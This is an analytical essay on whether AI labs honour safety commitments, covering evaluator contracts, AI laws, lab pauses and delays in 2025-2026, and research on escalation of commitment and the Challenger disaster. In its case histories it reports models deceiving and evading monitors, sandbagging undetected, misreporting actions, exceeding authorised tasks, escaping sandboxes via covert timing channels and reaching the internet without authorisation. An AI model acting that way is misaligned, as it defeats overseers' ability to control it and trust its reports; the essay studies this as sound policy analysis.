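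What an embedded evaluator can publish depends heavily on its contract, as Apollo's terms with OpenAI show. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in conversation, such as that the team skipped a test, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could therefore keep a remark that Apollo can't verify out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so refusing would have some downside for OpenAI. thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners but concludes that they don't meet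 Altman's pledge.

Under the published terms, none of the four organisations can delay a release or stop a training run. A lab could give them some power to do so by promising not to advance a model to the next stage while an evaluator's written objection remains unanswered.

### What the law adds

Several laws now require labs to do some of what they once only promised. The table covers three of them.

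| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents; protect certain employees who report dangers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | California sued OpenAI in November, possibly under other laws |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 | Main duties not yet in force |
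| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | The Commission had held its powers for four months |

SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's internal governance but doesn't require an independent decision-maker, so a framework that gives the chief executive the final decision complies. California can seek a penalty if the company violates its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, but the state can't use SB 53 to block a model.

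A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value when it went public in November, which Hot Air put at roughly $1.5 trillion. A fine that small would do almost nothing to deter the company from breaking a promise. The publicity and legal discovery from a lawsuit might deter it much more. When California sued OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. If the case rests on SB 53, a court may have to decide what it means to follow a framework that leaves so much to judgment.

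The EU's penalties are large enough to matter, since a company with €50 billion in annual turnover could be fined €1.5 billion. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which makes it the only outside authority in the table with something like a veto. But this power is limited to the European market and mostly affects models released there, so it would do little about a dangerous model that a lab in San Francisco uses only for its own research.

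A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet the duties the EU places on them. Signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they proceed, to assign responsibility for those risks within the company, and in most cases to have independent evaluators test the model. The company still makes the final decision, but the code gives a regulator documents to check that decision against.

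Securities law can help too, now that Anthropic is a listed company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training run it says it has delayed, or can check when the delay ends. The blog distrusts nearly everything else about the announcement but accepts that the company did move the date, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

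### Amodei's proposal for a public veto

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation that would take some of these decisions away from AI company executives like himself. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and would have to accept embedded evaluators. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, subject to a defined administrative process. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

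The remaining principle is a speed limit. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop more capable successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would limit a company to 26 generations of models a year, each helping to build the next. A 60-day wait would limit it to six, and a 90-day wait to four. The company could keep using its older models in the meantime, so the rule would limit how quickly models could help build their successors without stopping other research.

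Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would control the off switch. A regulator can be captured, timid or vindictive, and the term "unacceptable risk" gives it wide discretion. The usual remedies are published reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal, which would have to be part of the administrative process Amodei mentions.

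Le Pogam also thinks that large labs would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and Hot Air suspects that this is the purpose. Responding to the September essay, Karpf (2026) had asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The suspicion is fair, since a waiting period hurts a leader less if everyone behind it must also wait. But a rule that benefits its author can still be a good one. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage by applying the rule only to companies that train the most capable models, which few newcomers do.

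Other critics want much stricter limits than Amodei proposes. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei calls his principles a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption of state laws, so states could go further.

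Enforcement would be difficult whichever side prevailed. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic alone decides what counts as capabilities work, which its 14-day rule forbids, and what counts as safety work, which the rule exempts. A law with the same exemption would have the same problem unless evaluators inside the lab could see what the model was working on. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, and agencies enforcing such a law would need that support. METR's review of Anthropic's February report did not appear until May, after a 60-day wait would have expired.

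The statute would therefore have to specify what happens to a model while the agency is deciding. If the company may proceed until the government blocks it, a slow or understaffed agency will block very little. If the company has to wait for approval, the same agency could hold up harmless models for months, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby for more agency funding.

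## What leaders did when bad results arrived

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to act on unwelcome findings about their own models, which gives some evidence about whether labs keep promises of this kind. For each case, it is useful to know what the lab found, what its policy required, what its leaders did, how long this took and what the lab gave up, and whether anyone had written the response down beforehand. A written plan matters because it affects how well one case predicts the next. A chief executive who pauses training because she is alarmed may protect the public as well as one who follows a written rule, but without a rule, a less alarmed successor might not pause after a similar result.

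The record probably overstates how well the labs responded, because most of it comes from their own announcements. A lab that found a danger and ignored it would have little reason to announce that.

### Three thresholds and no known delay

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time the same day. It could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its policy therefore required it to act as if the model had crossed the threshold, even though it had not established that the model had. It added classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and it limited how fast data can leave its servers to make it hard for a thief to copy the weights unnoticed. Anthropic had written this response down well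 in advance, although it had narrowed the security standard eight days before the release.

OpenAI reached a similar finding two months later. In June 2025 it had described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold for biology, a precedent it recalls in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer, and treated it as High. This too was a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI released the model with safeguards in place, as its framework required.

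OpenAI had a longer warning before it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports results from "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. OpenAI warned that some upcoming models might reach High. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

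In all three cases the lab treated its own uncertainty as a reason to respond, which is the cautious way to read a threshold. It also had safeguards ready, and neither company reported a delay. Commitments are supposed to work this way, with most of the effort coming before the result. But these cases show little about what leaders would do if a commitment blocked a launch, because a lab that has already built its safeguards loses little by declaring a threshold met. If the safeguards were a year away, leaders might well treat the same ambiguous scores as a reason for more testing.

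### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that only a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies would get its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic was the first AI company to limit a new model in this way, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Its policy had no cyber threshold, so releasing the model to everyone would not have broken it.

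The restriction presumably cost Anthropic sales, but it lasted only about two months, until the company released a safer version of Mythos in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called that release "deliberately more conservative". So Anthropic's leaders did more than their policy required, but they did not promise to do the same for the next model.

Two days after the April announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising its own cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. This looks like an example of what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company pulls others towards better practices. But OpenAI had already started a pilot scheme for trusted cybersecurity users, so it may have limited access to the product anyway.

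### GPT-6 Astra: 27 days from warning to release

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. This was a much harder test than the earlier ones because the framework required adequate safeguards during development as well as before release, and many of them were not ready. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. It also told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

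OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and in the same post it judged the safeguards good enough for release. It began releasing the model on 3 September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company had not announced an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. It was probably shorter than 27 days, which assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra on the day of its warning.

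Some of OpenAI's evidence supports the decision. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and added traps to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The classifiers and monitors would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve for Astra.

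However, OpenAI was releasing its first Critical model, Astra, just as monitoring, one of its main safeguards, was becoming less reliable. Some of the monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests where researchers told it to do so, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

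It is hard to judge whether OpenAI kept its commitment here. It slowed down and strengthened its safeguards before the release. But it had never published the standard that safeguards for a Critical model must meet, so outsiders know only that OpenAI was satisfied with its safeguards.

### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra. The framework covered only the second, because its thresholds concern what a model can do in tests and did not call for a pause after an incident.

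The pause seems to have been mostly a response to the breach. Right after it, OpenAI stopped models in its research clusters from working on jobs where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one. In its September post, OpenAI described the two-week pause as following the breach and didn't mention the Astra finding as a cause. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference in the first week of August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". He was apparently speaking before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

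OpenAI stopped training after the breach. It also required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools in training or evaluation. On 7 August it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools, because the model might have reached the Critical threshold. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra and to other cyber work.

OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when the company restarted it with new safety and security requirements in place.

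### The September pause

The new requirements left at least one gap. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and internally using its most capable models. The Insider notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) links the pause to a wider set of disclosures, including agents accessing government websites without authorisation.

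Reports disagree about the date of the September incident. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September, while The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives 20 September. The later date is more likely because OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and said the pause lasted 11 days. If so, the incident happened 23 days after the company restarted its largest run.

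OpenAI used part of its pause in training to attack its own systems. Teams of AI agents looked for ways out of the restricted research environments and found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information without a network connection, through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's cache. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed training without live internet access. The models now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages.

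The Tribune reports that OpenAI said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. A more determined agent might still find a harder way. On 22 October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI published its own account the next day. By then training had been running again for three weeks, so the public could not judge the repairs before the company relied on them.

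The framework did not require this pause either. OpenAI's leaders stopped more of the company's work after two incidents than they had after any capability finding. An incident is harder to explain away than a test score, because it has already happened and other organisations may know about it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

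### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model held back for its behaviour

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. At the end of September it called off the launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

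This decision rested on alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves, whereas the framework's thresholds describe what a model can do. The framework still gave OpenAI a reason to care about the results, because the company had said that a model with Critical cyber abilities needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions, and a successor to Astra would presumably have similar abilities. But when OpenAI explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", it didn't say where the bar was or whether anyone had set it before the tests.

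News reports also disagree about whether OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release or only delayed it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, calls it a cancellation, while Beaumont calls it a delay. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This suggests that the release is delayed, with no stated end date.

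The decision must have been unwelcome, since OpenAI announced it a day before its annual conference for software developers. But the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, so the decision wasn't ruinous. OpenAI also had reasons to look careful that week, because it had just paused training and AI executives were about to meet President Trump. The test results were real, but OpenAI might have decided differently without those other reasons.

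### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. The company wants at least six weeks to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay.

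Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at detecting misuse, which has delayed some launches. The company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei calls this wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

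Anthropic's policy did not require it to delay anything when it met its threshold for automated AI research, and Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. The finding may still have influenced him. Anthropic had said it met the threshold less than three weeks before the delay, and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who had promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy, is also its Responsible Scaling Officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he said the report would come with new steps on safety and security because AI was improving so quickly.

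Amodei described a six-week delay to pretraining as "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay uses up almost half of it. The delay looks smaller compared with Anthropic's own pace. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If that rate held for a year and Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, it would still make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. The real loss should be smaller than six weeks of progress, because Anthropic can keep working on its existing models while pretraining waits.

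Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported. The rise may have had other causes, and investors might have reacted very differently to a six-month delay. But labs usually justify exceptions by saying that stopping while competitors continue would hurt them badly, and this short stop did no visible harm.

Anthropic's releases restart when the classifiers "improve", and pretraining starts when the company is satisfied. It has published no measure for either condition, so outsiders will find it hard to tell when the restrictions should end, and the company could end both early without breaking a promise.

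### What employees feared

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that people at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the sources claimed that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. They also claimed that in some tests, keeping the systems under control had been difficult or even impossible.

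Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The sources also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that another option under consideration was to offer the most advanced systems only for business, scientific and mathematical uses.

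Two dozen anonymous sources can't establish what most employees think. The claim about concealed reasoning is the most credible, because it fits what OpenAI had published about GPT-6 Astra and its stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The sources also feared that executives would put profit before safety. The recent pauses count somewhat against that prediction, but OpenAI and Anthropic made them while they still had other strong models to sell. The employees may be thinking of a time when caution would cost the companies much more.

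OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic can therefore get only limited protection from holding back a release, since a model can deceive its monitors inside the lab too.

The report came too late to have caused Anthropic's delay, because the company had already disclosed one in its prospectus.

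### Reports that came late or not at all

Labs have also broken or stretched promises that were much easier to keep. A safety report describes which dangerous capabilities a lab tested for and what it found. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the lab should have responded.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety information about the model, a short model card, 22 days later. Google's view was that the report could wait because the release was experimental, but people were already using the model. The card disclosed that the model had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks under Google's safety framework, although Google concluded that it was still below the threshold itself. Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards, which was a sensible response. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed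 a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was keeping them.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later. The company had signed the Seoul commitments too. During those six weeks, users and regulators had no account from xAI of whether it had tested the model for help with weapons.

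OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. This was more defensible than Google's use of "experimental", since OpenAI already had more capable models, but it also let the lab decide whether it owed a report by choosing a label. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

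Jennifer Wang and colleagues studied a wider set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored sixteen companies for public evidence of keeping eight commitments to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little above half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that a company showed no public evidence, so its actual security may be better than its score suggests.

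These scores give some reason for caution, though they don't show whether a lab would halt after a bad result. Publishing a document is far easier than delaying a product, and several companies failed to publish on time.

### Has any lab given up a finished model because of a threshold?

The table sorts the cases by what prompted the response. Its third column shows only whether a published policy called for the lab's main response.

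| Case | What prompted it | Required by policy? | What the lab did | Length of delay or pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Capability tests could not rule out the threshold | Yes | Released it with stronger safeguards | None known |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Precautionary High rating in biology | Yes | Released it with stronger safeguards | None known |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Precautionary High rating in cybersecurity | Yes | Released it with stronger safeguards | None known |
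| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Capability tests could not rule out Critical | Yes, but to an unpublished standard | Slowed development, then released it with limits on cyber use | At most 27 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Leaders' judgement about hacking ability | No | Limited access to selected companies | About two months |
| OpenAI's August pause | Mainly the Hugging Face breach | No | Stopped some training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
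| OpenAI's September pause | A model's unauthorised internet access | No | Stopped training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment tests | Not clearly | Withheld the model | No stated end |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Leaders' judgement | No | Delayed pretraining | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's hold on releases, November 2026 | Leaders' judgement that classifiers were too weak | Not clearly | Stopped general release of new frontier models | No stated end |
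| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Release of a new model | A public promise without a firm deadline | Published its safety information late | 22 days |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Release of a new model | A public promise without a firm deadline | Published its safety information late | Six weeks |

No lab is publicly known to have abandoned a finished model because of a capability threshold alone. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but OpenAI withheld it because of its behavior and may still release it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, but no threshold applied, and a safer version followed. A lab could have dropped a model quietly, since companies rarely explain why an internal model never reached customers.

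In all four cases where a lab acted on a threshold, it released the model with extra safeguards. The frameworks allow this, so it isn't evidence of bad faith. The safeguards may have been good enough each time, or a company with a product waiting may usually judge them good enough. Four cases are too few to tell. Even if they were independent draws from the same process, which they aren't, they would be compatible with labs abandoning as many as 53 percent of such models in the long run.

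Of the responses that clearly rested on a written threshold, only the one for GPT-6 Astra is known to have delayed anything, and by less than four weeks. The longer stops mostly happened for other reasons. OpenAI stopped training after incidents, and it withheld a model because of alignment tests. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and postponed its next model because its leaders thought they should. The frameworks may have helped indirectly, by giving the companies evaluators who could spot problems and executives used to hearing about them. But different leaders could have declined to take most of these steps without breaking a written promise.

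Drafters could make such stops depend less on who is in charge by adding two triggers to the capability thresholds: an incident in which a model gets past a security boundary, and a failed alignment test, with the passing score fixed before the test. OpenAI acted on both kinds of evidence in 2026, so adding these triggers would mostly commit it to doing the same again.

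## Why organisations fail to carry out plans they have agreed

The pauses of 2026 were short, and most began because a few leaders wanted them. A longer stop would depend on hundreds of other people, many of whom could delay or work around it. In 2023, Raymond Arnold of Lightcone Infrastructure, a small nonprofit in the AI safety community, argued that such a stop would be hard even for a lab whose leaders sincerely meant to carry it out, and that the labs were not treating the problem as urgent.

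Arnold imagined a lab that uses each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Before every step, somebody has to ask whether the next model is safe to run, and an indefinite pause has to be a real possibility. But the danger signs are subtle, and people are bad at noticing things that would force them to abandon a major plan. Projects are also hard to stop. A manager who halts one can leave the staff idle, which demoralises them, or let them find their own work, which may make models more capable. Inventing tasks for them takes time the manager needs to think about the danger. Staff who don't know the plan may fear for their jobs and press for work to resume, and researchers who disagree with the pause can leave and do the same work for a rival.

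Arnold concluded that everyone in a position of power, including engineers who could take important insights to another company, must see readiness to stop as one of their main duties. He thought organisational readiness had to be among a lab's top three priorities, whereas people at the labs seemed to put it in their top seven. His evidence was a decade of trying to change how groups work, and he admitted that it might not persuade someone with different experience.

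A short stop probably does not require everyone to share Arnold's view of the job. OpenAI halted training twice in 2026, and it is unlikely that every manager and senior engineer there shared it. But staff can easily wait out 11 days, whereas a pause with no end date would give their fears time to grow and rivals time to recruit them. A lab can prepare by writing down what each team will do during a pause and promising that nobody will be laid off because of it. Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety and security work in November was a step in this direction.

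### Where safety cultures come from

Arnold's model was the high-reliability organisation, which runs a complex and dangerous system with very few serious failures. The standard examples are nuclear power plants, airports and aircraft carriers. Researchers attribute their record to five habits: staff study near misses, distrust simple explanations, watch what is happening now, prepare to recover from surprises, and in a crisis let whoever knows most about the problem decide, regardless of rank.

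According to this research, people who have a plan also tend to interpret events to fit it, and may overlook a danger the plan didn't mention. OpenAI's thresholds, for example, did not cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach. A lab with pre-committed responses therefore also needs people who look for dangers its thresholds don't cover.

Such habits take years to build. Arnold cites an American healthcare provider with five hospitals that reported far fewer serious safety events after about eight years of work on its culture. He isn't sure he believes the figures, and he notes that hospitals have an easier task because they can see when they have harmed a patient. If eight years is even roughly right, a lab that starts building these habits only after a bad evaluation result will be too late.

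One reader replied that only outside regulation produces these cultures. He predicted that almost any company with highly developed risk management would face a government able to punish it. The pattern is real, but it is weak evidence that regulation is the cause, since governments regulate dangerous industries, and those industries have their own reasons to be careful. Regulation also doesn't guarantee such a culture. A former worker in a biology lab told Arnold that staff did as little for safety as they could get away with, while their leaders argued for the lowest safety category available. Another reader described a high-containment lab whose staff had trained for about a month and passed an exam, yet put off replacing the filters and batteries in their protective suits. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that a lab could comply with a safety law and still have few people ready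 to stop.

Another reply was that companies developing chips or self-driving cars are a better model because, like AI labs, they create something new under time pressure. Their testing team is often larger than the design team and is rewarded for finding important faults. Senior leaders, including the chief executive, review the evidence and decide whether to release the product, wait, or release a reduced version, such as a self-driving car that may start in a few areas and only in good weather. OpenAI's staged reviews and its limited release of Astra resemble this approach. The comparison is weaker on incentives. A serious fault in a chip can ruin the company that made it, so its leaders want to hear about the fault for their own sake, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders.

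### Investing more after a bad result

Even leaders who want accurate news may respond badly to it if they chose the project. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for development, and the others learned that somebody else had chosen. Staw then told half of each group that the chosen division had done well over the next five years and the other half that it had done badly. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

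Students who had made the choice themselves and seen it fail gave the chosen division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it between $8 million and $9 million. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. Staw attributed it to self-justification, meaning that the students invested again partly to show they had been right the first time.

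The finding has not replicated reliably. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave more money to the more successful division, whether or not they had made the first choice. The study found no sign of Staw's pattern, an interaction between responsibility and failure (*p* = 0.70). However, Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, and the replication left this step out. If escalation depends on having defended a decision, the omission could explain part of the difference, and the effect could still apply to a lab's leaders, who will usually have defended their model to investors and staff.

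Other replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an open-science database of replications, classes the Polish study as a failed replication and a 2022 study as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered replication, reports partial support for Staw's findings.

There is broader support for the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of the money already spent on it, which is one possible cause of escalation. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 estimates from studies published since 1976 and found clear evidence of it. The effect was particularly large among students and young people, so experiments on students may overstate it for executives. But familiarity with economic decisions,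 such as training in economics, did not reliably prevent it. In one study they review, people's willingness to spend more on a project rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent. If this holds for labs, a dangerous result will be harder to act on near the end of training than near the beginning. That is a reason to test partly trained models, although some dangerous abilities may appear only late in training.

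Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput studied 132 California banks over nine years and reported in 1997 that banks set aside more money for bad loans, and wrote off more of them, after senior managers left. New managers had less reason to defend the old loans, though a bank may also replace its managers because it has already decided to deal with its bad loans.

How escalation happens matters for the design of a commitment. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports four experiments on how people handle further information after a bad result. In the three that examined how people searched for information, those responsible for the failing choice did not look selectively for good news. But they judged the information they had in favour of reinvestment, and this bias accounted for part of their extra spending. Schultze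 and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that people can easily check that they have read both sides, but find it hard to notice that they are finding more faults in one.

A lab's leaders might sincerely ask for every relevant test after a bad evaluation and still interpret the results too favourably. More testing won't correct this, and a written safety argument leaves more room for this bias than a fixed score does. It would be better for someone who didn't choose the project to judge the evidence. Replacing a leader with someone else from the lab may not be enough, since the successor may have wanted the model just as much.

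The comparison with labs is limited because Staw's failing division was losing money, whereas a model that meets a capability threshold may be the best product the lab has ever made. The abilities that make the model dangerous may also make it valuable, so the lab's leaders could have a commercial motive to continue even without a psychological bias.

### A dangerous product that makes money

*Social Irresponsibility in Management* (Armstrong, 1977) reports a role-play that is closer to the lab's position, in which groups acted as managers of a company whose drug, Panalba, was dangerous. None of the 57 groups given the standard version was willing to withdraw the drug, and 79 percent took active steps to prevent its removal. When Armstrong described the decision to people in a questionnaire, 97 percent called it irresponsible.

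People in the role did the opposite of what people outside it clearly saw the company should do. This is the most worrying result here for anyone who relies on a promise made in advance, because an executive who signs a commitment a year before any bad result may be answering much as the questionnaire respondents did.

But the exercise put no real patients at risk, and the groups had no earlier promise to break. Real executives must also expect lawsuits and angry employees. OpenAI did withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, so real leaders sometimes choose differently. However, labs face more honest disagreement about harm than the groups did, which makes an irresponsible decision easier to defend, and they can also use the marginal-risk argument.

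### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing seven people. The rubber rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had known for years that the rings sometimes suffered damage, and the night before the launch some of them had argued against it.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, as many people believed. Engineers first found damage to a ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. They investigated, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and classed the risk as acceptable. The next flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm this. When worse damage appeared, they analysed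 it in the same way and widened the range of damage they would accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a repeated departure from expected performance as normal.

On the eve of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F (12°C), as it had been for the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their data. Thiokol asked for a break in the conference call, and its managers overruled the engineers and recommended a launch, which took place at 36°F (2°C). One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas earlier reviews had required the company to prove that it was safe. In Vaughan's account, NASA's technical culture required numbers for any such claim, and the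 engineers had little except their judgment and a few worrying flights.

Better use of the existing records would have strengthened their case. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. The investigators later looked at all 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, including the undamaged ones. All four flights below 65°F had damage to the main joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones was 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4 percent. The investigators chose the 65°F cutoff after the accident, so this figure somewhat overstates the evidence, but the pattern was strong enough to justify a delay.

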